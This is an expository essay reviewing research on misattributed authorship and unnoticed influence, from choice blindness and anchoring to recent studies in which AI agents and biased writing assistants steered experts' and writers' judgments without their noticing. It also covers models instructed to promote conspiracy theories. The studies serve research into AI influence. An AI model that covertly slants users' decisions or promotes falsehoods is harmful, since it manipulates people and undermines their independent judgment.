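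The student also heard a word through her headphones on each trial, supposedly as a distraction, and believed that her partner was hearing different words. The confederate was actually hearing instructions, which on four trials were to move the cursor to a particular object, such as a swan, and stop there. The student heard "swan" 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials the confederate let the student stop wherever she liked.

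On average, students rated the forced stops as 52 per cent intended, close to the 56 per cent they gave the stops they were free to make. They rated forced stops as more intended when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts.

The evidence is limited for such a famous experiment. The confederate could not always get the cursor to the right object, and the experimenters excluded the failed attempts, which left 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing. Only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

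It is also unclear whether the students really did nothing. Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing an object named drew students towards it on the free trials. The cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object the student had just heard named, and 7.83 centimetres from it when the word had named something outside the picture, so there was no real difference. But students said in interviews afterwards that they had often searched for the objects they heard named. A student who was looking for the swan when the cursor stopped on it may have been truthfully reporting that she wanted to get there.

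Reimer also argues, in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, that two people moving one mouse constantly push and give way, so neither can tell exactly how much of the movement is her own. When asked how far she intended a stop, a student may have judged how hard her hand had pushed rather than whether her thought had caused anything. Following the philosopher Sven Walter, Reimer adds that people who clearly intended a stop should have scored it near 100. A score of 56 for free stops suggests that the students weren't sure they had intended those either.

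This explains the middling scores well, but not why they changed with the timing of the word, since the shared mouse was equally confusing whenever the word came. Perhaps students who couldn't tell how much they had pushed used the recent thought of a swan as a clue. That would be a more modest version of Wegner's theory, in which people use their thoughts to help decide unclear cases.

Wegner and Wheatley go much further, concluding that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, and that people are mistaken to believe their conscious thoughts cause their actions. The experiment can't establish this, just as an optical illusion can't establish that people never see what is in front of them. Knoblich and Repp (2009) consider Wegner's account too pessimistic about the mechanisms that give people accurate information about what they have caused. For hidden influence, it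 is enough that people can feel they did something they did not do.

### Thoughts that seem to be someone else's

In thought insertion, a symptom most often associated with schizophrenia, a person is convinced that some of the thoughts in her mind belong to someone else, who has put them there. One patient described looking out at a pleasant garden while the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews came into her mind, as though he were flashing pictures onto a screen. Thought insertion differs from hearing voices because the person experiences the thoughts as inside her own mind.

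This belief is puzzling because we normally assume that we are the ones thinking the thoughts in our minds. In *When Self-Consciousness Breaks* (2000), the philosophers Stephens and Graham explain it by distinguishing the sense of subjectivity, the experience of a thought as occurring in me, from the sense of agency, the experience of being its author. The two usually occur together, but on their view, patients with thought insertion keep the sense of subjectivity and lose the sense of agency. The patient is therefore mistaken about who was thinking the thought about the garden, though she is right that it occurred in her.

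An advertising jingle stuck in someone's head shows why the distinction is useful but may not be enough. She knows that the jingle is in her own mind and that she isn't choosing to think of it, yet she doesn't conclude that the advertiser is thinking it there. So losing the sense of agency can't fully explain thought insertion. Maiese, in *Thought insertion as a disownership symptom*, argues that patients also lose the sense of ownership, so that a thought can occur in a patient's experience without seeming to belong to her. Maiese supports this by pointing to other symptoms of schizophrenia, such as feeling alienated from one's own body.

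Wegner's conditions suggest how a thought might come to seem foreign. Wegner and Wheatley discuss the psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman's proposal about hearing voices. If the words "Eat the wax fruit" come to mind during a conversation about the weather, they fail the consistency condition because they don't fit anything the person was thinking or trying to think, and she may attribute them to somebody else.

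A failure of exclusivity can have a similar effect on healthy people. In a technique called facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of someone with a communication disorder at a keyboard. Helpers have been convinced that the other person was communicating, although the helpers produced all the text themselves. Wegner and Valerie Fuller imitated this with students, who rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys beneath the fingers of a confederate. They asked the students to sense the confederate's tiny muscle movements and press the keys on the confederate's behalf. The confederate could not hear the questions, but the students answered 87 per cent of them correctly and credited the confederate with 37 per cent of the influence on the answers.

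Healthy people will also disown thoughts if they can attribute them to someone else. Swiney and Sousa (2013) told volunteers that a machine could transfer thoughts from another person's mind, and asked them to click a mouse whenever a particular word came to mind that was not their own thought. Within five minutes, 72 per cent had clicked at least once. Some may have clicked to please the experimenters, though they had been told that it was fine to experience nothing.

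The errors fall into two groups, according to where a thought or action came from and where the person judges that it came from.

| | Judged to be one's own | Judged to be someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| **Came from oneself** | Correct | Thought insertion; crediting a partner with one's own ideas; facilitated communication |
| **Came from someone else** | Unconscious plagiarism; the forced stops in "I Spy", if the confederate alone made them | Correct |

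Many real cases fall between the rows. The pendulum solution, for example, came partly from Maier and partly from his students.

### Supplying the clues

If people infer from clues that a thought is their own, an outsider who supplies those clues should be able to make them feel that they authored it. Preston and Wegner tested this by manipulating effort. Solving a problem usually takes effort, which stops when the answer arrives, so they expected people to claim an answer as their own more often if something else had made them strain beforehand and relax as it appeared.

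In their first experiment, each of 26 students believed she was taking turns at anagrams with a partner in the next room, but the computer ran each student's session separately. An anagram such as OLCKC stayed on the screen for four seconds, and then its solution appeared. Whenever a red dot came up, the student squeezed a handgrip. After a short break, she took a surprise memory test on whose turn each word had been and whether she had solved it in time.

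Students claimed 10.5 per cent of their partner's solutions as their own when they squeezed a handgrip during the anagram and released it for the solution. The rate was 6.2 per cent when they never squeezed, 5.0 per cent when they squeezed only for the solution, and 2.8 per cent when they squeezed throughout. A second experiment, with 51 students, replaced the handgrip with pale yellow letters that were hard to read. The rate was 8.8 per cent when a yellow anagram was followed by a black solution, and about 6 per cent otherwise.

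Silent solving probably doesn't explain the pattern. A student could have silently solved an anagram on her partner's turn, which would make her claim partly true, but squeezing the grip made no difference to how many anagrams students solved on their own turns. Preston and Wegner also reject the idea that the grip merely distracted people from noticing whose turn it was. If it had, squeezing throughout should have caused the most errors, but it caused the fewest. Their results fit the broader form of source monitoring, in which signs of mental work are a reason to think an idea is one's own.

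The feeling of authorship was still informative. When effort did not follow the misleading pattern, students claimed about 40 per cent of the solutions they had found themselves and about 5 per cent of their partner's, a ratio of roughly eight to one. When it did, the figures were 48 and 10.5 per cent, a ratio of less than five to one. An outsider who controls the clues can therefore make the feeling less reliable as evidence.

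Warnings helped only partly. Preston and Wegner told some students at the start that yellow letters might make an anagram feel harder. These students plagiarised about half as often as the others (5.8 against 10.9 per cent), but they were still more likely to claim an answer after the misleading pattern. In a separate experiment, the difference between the patterns disappeared when students reported the colour of the letters after every anagram. The general warning seems to have made students more cautious overall, whereas noting the colour each time seems to have let them discount its effect where it applied.

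Outsiders can supply such clues in other ways. When a magician "forces" a card, the spectator makes a seemingly free choice but gets the card the magician intended. *The apparent action causation*, by Pailhès and Kuhn, uses forcing to study the illusion that a person's own action caused the outcome. In choice-blindness experiments, people give reasons for choices they did not make. Maier's students were already struggling when he gave his hint, so the idea of a pendulum followed real effort, fitted the problem and had no other obvious cause.

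A thought that feels foreign may have come from someone else, but it may also be the person's own. Patients with thought insertion feel strongly that a thought came from outside, even though their own brains produced it. Sudden insights, which can arrive with little effort while a person is thinking about something else, also often seem to come from nowhere. Similarly, a language model may deny writing a passage in its own turn, but the denial doesn't show who wrote it.

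## Why people's accounts of their reasoning leave out the influence

People asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name will probably say that it just came to them, but they readily give reasons for liking a friend or taking a job. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where such reasons come from. Their students remembered the word pair "ocean–moon" but, when asked why they had named Tide as a detergent, said that their mothers used it.

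### General theories instead of memories

Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot report accurately how a particular thing affected their judgement, choice or solution to a problem. When people try, they may rely on general theories about what causes what, rather than on any memory of how they reached the conclusion. On this view, people who identify the right cause do so because their theory happens to fit the case.

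Suppose someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, thought of the obvious answer, and checked only that the people he most dislikes weren't there. Except for that check, an onlooker could have reached the same explanation in the same way.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows what she is attending to, what she feels and what she plans, usually better than anyone else. They doubt that she knows the process that leads from these to a judgement. They think people confuse the process with its intermediate results, some of which do come to mind. An acquaintance of theirs insisted that he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But he couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

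### Four identical pairs of stockings

Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, many with a worried look that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was insane.

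The preference for the right may not be general. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people choosing among similar things, such as highlighter pens or chairs, tended to take one from the middle. Some of the shoppers may also have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson admit.

Ben Newell and David Shanks object in a 2014 review that many claims about unconscious influence rest on weak tests of awareness. They think researchers have to ask people about whatever actually drove the decision. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far, and some may have preferred the newer pair whenever they could see no difference. If so, the position affected only the order in which they looked, and a shopper who said "this pair seemed better" was describing her decision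 correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics about introspection have tested whether people know what caused their decision-making, when they should have tested whether people know the decision-making itself.

This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it gives little protection against hidden influence. A shopkeeper who wants to sell a certain pair can exploit the order in which customers look at them. A customer may then describe her comparisons accurately but leave out why they favoured that pair.

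People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed 90 students a documentary, some of them with a power saw running in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. They reported the same emotional impact as the others, though 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. People expect a noisy saw or a vivid description to affect them, so whether someone names an influence doesn't establish whether it had an effect.

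### Comparing participants with observers

If people explain themselves from shared theories, outsiders with the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilt coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The women judged the applicant in four ways and then said how each of the five factors had affected each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

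The results are correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what had affected their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, where everybody knows that grades should count. But the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgements, both groups were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows only the general situation.

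That standard is good, but the experiment applied it poorly. Each correlation compares group averages for only five factors. If one woman liked the applicant more for spilling the coffee and another liked her less, and both knew it, their knowledge would cancel out in the average. Psychologists who reanalysed the data in 1978 found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that the comparison with observers is confounded, and that participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected.

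In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran a much better version of the test, in five studies with 1,144 people in total. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers inferred the weights each person had actually used from their choices, allowing for shortcuts such as deciding on one attribute alone. For the average person, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films.

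This is high: *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports that such correlations typically fell between 0.40 and 0.70 in earlier research. It is also higher than experts expected. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted 0.44 on average, with senior academics the most pessimistic.

The observers in this experiment saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights accurately. Even so, the choosers' own reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the real weights as the observers' estimates did. The choosers must therefore have known something that they could not have inferred from their visible choices or common sense. Morris and colleagues suggest that they knew it by introspection, though the choosers could also have drawn on what they had learnt about their own tastes over the years.

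The conditions made accurate reports easier, because the experimenters told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every attribute was on the screen and was a sensible reason for choosing a home. About half the people in the studies of homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, though the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Farber (2026) found much weaker agreement between reports and choices for food, with 471 participants and nine attributes. Only 12.9 per cent of them named the attribute that their choices showed to be most important, when a random guess would be right about 11 per cent of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which isn't many for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatch may come from the estimates.

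Nisbett and Wilson therefore underestimated how well people know what they are weighing up. Morris and colleagues did not test whether people notice when an outsider changes the weight they give each consideration.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

It is usually hard to prove that a particular person's explanation is false. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to do it with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. According to *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020), the experimenter sometimes hid a second photograph behind each visible one. When the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid over the hidden one, which showed the other woman. The participant picked it up and explained why they had chosen it.

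Participants chose between two faces in each of 15 pairs, and in three of the pairs the researchers swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at once, and no more than 26 per cent including those they mentioned only later. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down, and some of those reasons fitted only that face. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Before revealing the swaps, they asked participants whether they would notice if someone switched their choices, and almost everyone said yes.

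Later analyses found no emotional or semantic difference between explanations of swapped choices and explanations of real ones. This shows that a listener can't tell whether an explanation is true from how it sounds. It doesn't show that people invent all their explanations, because someone who remembers her reasons may use the same words as someone who makes them up.

Most people don't care much about strangers' faces, so Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried the same thing with politics in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Swedish students used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning schools from local to national control. The software secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant, including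 the two altered ones. Participants read each proposal aloud and stated their answer, and half of them also explained their reasons. All participants could correct an answer by pressing a button.

Participants did not correct about half of the false answers, both in the first experiment (140 people) and in a repeat (232 people). They were more likely to correct answers they had been confident about. In the second experiment, people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also made more corrections, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

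A few minutes later, participants answered the same questions on paper. Where they had accepted a false answer, about 70 per cent of their new answers were on the opposite side from their original opinion. A week later, the figure was 41 per cent in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second. For answers that the software had not changed, the figure was between 11 and 17 per cent.

These figures may overstate the effect, because people whose opinions were already weak were more likely to accept a false answer. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers and all the unaltered ones, since the software chose at random which to alter. The alteration moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale after a few minutes and by 5 to 7 points after a week, which is still a lot given that it involved no argument.

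Strandberg and colleagues also report that people who explained their reasons changed more. When people had only confirmed their answers, accepted false answers moved opinions by about 17 points more than corrected ones. When people had also defended their answers, the difference was about 26 points. This fits the idea that people talk themselves into a view, but the evidence for it is weaker. People asked for reasons corrected more of the false answers (about 55 per cent, against 45), so those who still accepted them may have been unusually easy to move. Across all the altered answers, the extra shift was only about 3 points and could easily have been chance. People who spoke for longer in defence of a false answer also did not change their minds more.

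Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) showed that people are much less prone to choice blindness if they describe how they made a choice before anyone tampers with it. They repeated the experiment with photographs, but on some trials a trained interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had just made their choice. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can become aware of their decision processes if someone guides them. But a person who has spent several minutes describing her choice will also remember the face better, and that alone could help her notice a different one.

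### Scrutiny of one's own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, used choice blindness to test how carefully people check arguments they believe are their own. In their first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their answers. On one problem, the experimenters told participants they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as the other person's.

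Afterwards, 53 per cent said they had noticed the switch. Of the others, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46 per cent said they had noticed, and 58 per cent of the rest rejected their own argument. The true detection rates were probably lower, since most who claimed to have noticed couldn't say which problem it was.

In the first experiment, people rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for right ones, so they weren't just being contrary. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Its participants had also given quick answers before writing any arguments. Writing the arguments hardly improved their answers, because people mostly defended whatever they had first thought, and were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. They found the flaws in their arguments only when they thought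 someone else had written them.

But the experiment changed two things at once. The argument seemed to come from another person, and it supported an answer that the participant believed she had not given. Trouche and colleagues think that people look closely because they disagree with the conclusion. In practice, people tend to agree with arguments they consider their own, so someone who has absorbed an outsider's argument and now takes it for her own is likely to check it less carefully.

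### Forced cards, listing prices and advertisements

Magicians who force a card act before the choice is made, whereas in choice blindness the outsider acts afterwards. In a study published in 2015, the magician and psychologist Jay Olson flicked through a deck in front of more than 100 people and asked each of them to choose a card by sight. He let one card show for slightly longer than the others. People chose it 98 per cent of the time, and only 9 per cent noticed that he had influenced them. The rest may have reported accurately that they picked a card they had seen, without realising that he had made that card the easiest to see.

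Experts can miss an influence on their professional judgments. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) asked estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, to visit a house and estimate its value. Each agent received the same information packet, except that the listing price ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. The agents' average estimate was about $7,400 higher with the highest listing price than with the lowest, which is 41 per cent of the difference between those prices. For business students, the figure was 48 per cent. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which a number people have seen shifts their later estimates towards it. The students admitted that the listing price had affected them, but the agents denied it.

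This part of the research involved only about 20 agents. Taking account of a listing price isn't always a mistake, since it may reflect something the seller knows about the house, but the agents were wrong about what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's theory explains this well. It holds that professionals learn explicit rules for making their judgements and recite those rules when asked how they reached one. Their answer is accurate as long as they followed the rules. An agent learns to look at size, condition and recent sales, so she is likely to mention those whether or not the listing price also affected her.

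An advertisement can influence a choice even more indirectly, by changing how people read the facts they see later. In *How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness*, Russo and Chaxel (2010) asked students to choose between two beach resorts, Club Zephyr and Club Helios. The students read five descriptions, which the researchers had rewritten until they favoured neither resort. Some also watched a commercial for each resort, either before or after reading. The researchers had picked the commercials so that most students would prefer Zephyr's.

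Zephyr was the choice of 49 per cent of students who saw no commercials, 52 per cent of those who saw them last, and 68 per cent of those who saw them first. Students rated each description as they read it, and those who had already seen the commercials leaned about twice as far towards whichever resort they currently preferred. The commercials seem to have given Zephyr an early lead, and the students then read neutral information as supporting it.

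The students also divided 100 points among the commercials and descriptions to show how much each had mattered. The commercials received 19.2 points from those who saw them first and 18.9 from those who saw them last. So the students knew that the commercials had affected them directly, but those who saw them first gave them no extra credit for affecting how they read the descriptions. The evidence is modest, with about 44 students in each group and only a marginally significant difference in choices between seeing the commercials first and last. If the explanation is right, it would not help a student to disregard the commercials when making her final choice, because she would still be relying on descriptions she had read with a bias.

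### The bias blind spot

Russo and Chaxel also asked the students how many points a typical student would give the commercials. On average, they answered 24.8, compared with 19.1 for themselves. This is an example of the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. The psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues named it in 2002. In a later sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85 per cent thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person claimed to be more biased.

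Pronin and Matthew Kugler traced the difference to the evidence people use. People look at others' behavior to judge whether they are biased, but search their own thoughts to judge themselves. When they find no biased motive there, they conclude that they were fair. Pronin and Kugler also recorded people thinking aloud about whether bias had affected one of their answers, and played the recordings to others. The speakers had mostly reassured themselves that it had not, but the listeners were not persuaded.

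The estate agents could have made the same mistake. An agent who tried to remember deciding to copy the listing price would have recalled nothing, because she need not have made any such decision.

### Which influences people miss

People can fail to notice an influence only if there was one, and some famous influences are now in doubt. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students who had rearranged sentences containing words associated with old age walked away more slowly, without realising that the words had affected them. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated this kind of experiment, known as priming, with more people and automatic timing. They found no slowing, so the students in the original study who denied any effect may have been right. In a second experiment by Doyen's team, the slowing appeared only when the experimenters expected it.

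Replication failures extend well beyond priming. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, notes that when a large project repeated a representative sample of studies in 2015, only a quarter of the social psychology experiments replicated. Choice blindness has held up much better, and researchers have found it with jam, tea and financial decisions as well as faces and politics. The results on stockings and resort commercials are less secure.

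Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who first published their work on verbal reports in 1980, help explain why some studies find much more self-knowledge than others. They argue that people report reliably on what they are attending to if they say it aloud during a task or very soon afterwards. People become unreliable when they are asked about something they never attended to, or when they have to reconstruct their reasons later. A shopper thinking aloud might well say that one item feels softer, but she would be unlikely to mention that it is on the right. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked the kinds of questions that people answer unreliably, and they accepted that people might do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision or coached them in introspection. The two sides therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest.

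People will usually name an influence correctly if they noticed it, if it is the sort of thing they expect to matter, and if nothing else seems a better explanation. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a man who is approached and hit by a stranger will know why he dislikes the stranger. Morris and colleagues' participants were in a similar position, with nine sensible reasons in front of them.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people are likely to miss several other kinds of influence:

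- the order or position in which they saw the options, and numbers they saw shortly before making an estimate;
- tone of voice, posture and other behaviour that they have few words for;
- things that did not happen, such as a friendly greeting that never came;
- small causes of large effects, as when insomniacs blame stress and overlook an overheated bedroom.

Delay makes all of these harder to identify. Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations to become more stereotyped as their memories fade. Someone who wants to know what influenced her should write down what she has seen and heard, and what she thinks so far, before she reaches a conclusion. She should include things that seem irrelevant, because an estate agent who recorded only what she thought mattered might well leave out the listing price.

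## Thinking with AI help and taking the result for one's own

An estate agent who sees a listing price then values the house on her own, but people who work with an AI assistant get suggestions throughout the job. These usually come with reasons, so people can pick up an argument along with a conclusion. Some experiments on this have found very large effects and others almost none. The results are easy to misread because being swayed by an AI, not noticing its influence, and taking the result for one's own are separate things, and evidence of one doesn't establish the others. A barrister may sway a juror who knows exactly what the barrister is doing, and a minister may put her name to a speech that she knows somebody else wrote.

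### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People usually assume that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks such as writing and running code. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes its test of that assumption in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The full report, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, covers 50 professional analysts who specialised in causal inference, the part of statistics used to work out what caused what.

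According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, 65 per cent of the participants had a postgraduate degree or more than six years' experience, and all had passed a test on causal inference. Their client was Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative. About 40 per cent of its members had joined a subsidised advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. The service was worth keeping if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4 per cent, but the board hadn't said how to measure productivity.

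Each analyst therefore had to make several decisions before reaching a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield for each dollar of operating costs;
- compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or compare their levels directly and adjust for other differences between them;
- estimate the effect on the enrolled farms, or on the full membership;
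- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code. A competent analyst could defend either option in each decision, including the final recommendation. For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, to leave the data alone, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

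Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts followed the agent's lean 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent leaned towards it than when it leaned against it. Coin flips determined which way the agent leaned, so this agreement can't be explained just by the agent and the analysts both being good at statistics. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent opposed that side than if it agreed.

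IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Expertise did seem to help in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* by Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026), in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. People who delegated more got through more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to break up the task and check the agent's work. The two results are reasonably compatible, because expertise can help people catch errors, and measuring yield per hectare is not an error.

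### The final recommendation

The agent's slant on the recommendation itself had a much weaker effect. It moved the analysts' advice by 17 points, short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). It may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but that 23-point effect is even less certain (p = 0.110).

The agent may not have needed to argue for a recommendation. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Each analytical decision could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 per cent, so an analyst who accepted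 the agent's methods could reach its conclusion through sound reasoning. The Allies also influenced the German command through its premises before Normandy, although they had to lie to do it.

An analyst who has no strong preference between two sound methods loses little by accepting a model's suggestion. The danger is greater when many analysts use the same model. Their results may agree because the model leans the same way every time, and a reader who takes the results for independent findings will be too confident. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus.

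Working without the agent had drawbacks too. Serious flaws in method or code turned up in 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it. Only 11 analysts worked without AI, so these percentages amount to about six people out of 11 and three out of 50. The 11 had also chosen to work that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Still, the gap in flaws is wide enough that "do it yourself" is poor advice for someone mainly worried about technical mistakes.

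One weakness, which KIberblick notes, is that Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from picking their tests after seeing the data. The late registration hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which no reasonable choice of test would remove, but it gives more reason for caution about the borderline results on the recommendation.

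### The analysts' own accounts

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. But when the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

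The 15 per cent may understate how many analysts knew what had influenced them, because they were asked to justify their choices, and people usually do that by giving reasons. A surgeon explaining why she chose a certain operation will talk about the patient, even if she remembers which colleague suggested it. Maier, by contrast, asked his students where the pendulum idea had come from. Some analysts may also have thought the agent's part too obvious to mention, since the researchers had given them the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it.

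Even if every analyst knew, a reader checking their justifications would have found competent reasons for defensible choices and no sign that a coin flip had determined most of them. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Nearly half the analysts did not rate the recommendation as more their own, so the figure for authorship is less dramatic than it sounds. Those who did were not obviously wrong, since they had looked at the data, heard an honest argument and been free to reject it.

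The researchers suggest that agents should give the strongest arguments on both sides, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Asking first would protect the user only partly, because many analysts abandoned a side they had already taken, but it would leave a record of what the user thought before the agent responded.

### Biased writing assistants

An autocomplete assistant works more closely with its user than Claude Code did with the analysts, because it suggests her next words as she writes. In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments on such assistants in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. Participants wrote short pieces about contested public issues, such as the death penalty, and some had an AI assistant that kept suggesting how to continue, with suggestions that favoured one side.

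In a survey after the writing task, people who had used the biased assistant expressed opinions closer to its side than people who had written without it. Most of them did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Similar suggestions had less effect when people only read them as fixed text, so the assistant did more than bring certain arguments to mind.

This could happen for several reasons. A writer who accepts a suggestion has to fit it into her own paragraph, and may then think of more reasons to support it, as the Swedish students may have done when they defended political answers they had never given. She may also infer her opinion partly from what she has just written. Or she may want her survey answers to match her essay, and the shift might then be brief. Because the survey came straight after the writing, its results can't distinguish a lasting change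 of mind from a wish to be consistent.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift. Similarly, Preston and Wegner found that a general warning made people solving anagrams more cautious but didn't stop the misleading clues from working. A writer who knows that an assistant may be biased still has to decide whether each suggestion is slanted or just a good way to finish the sentence.

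The failed debriefing matters more, because researchers and companies often treat disclosure afterwards as a remedy, though it does not always fail. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. When the model was instructed to argue for the theory, belief rose substantially, but later corrections reversed the rise. A correction gives people a reason to reject a particular claim, whereas people debriefed about a biased assistant learn only that the source was unreliable, and by then they may have reasons for the opinion that no longer depend on the source. It probably also helps that many claims in a conspiracy theory can be shown to be false, whereas nobody can correct an opinion about the death penalty in that way.

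Costello and colleagues found that telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. That is encouraging for preventing the deliberate spread of falsehoods, but the instruction would have done little for the analysts, whose agent was already honest.

### Remembering which ideas came from an AI

People can give an AI credit only if they remember what it contributed. Tim Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people remember this in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025). In the study, 184 people came up with ideas and then elaborated on them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with AI.

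They were less likely to identify the source correctly when AI had been involved. Their memory was worst for mixed work, where either the person or the chatbot had thought of the idea and the other had helped to elaborate it. Source monitoring theory predicts this, because remembered effort is one of the clues people use to recognise their own thoughts, and someone who has spent ten minutes developing a chatbot's idea will later remember that effort. Much work with AI is mixed, including the analysts' hour with Claude Code.

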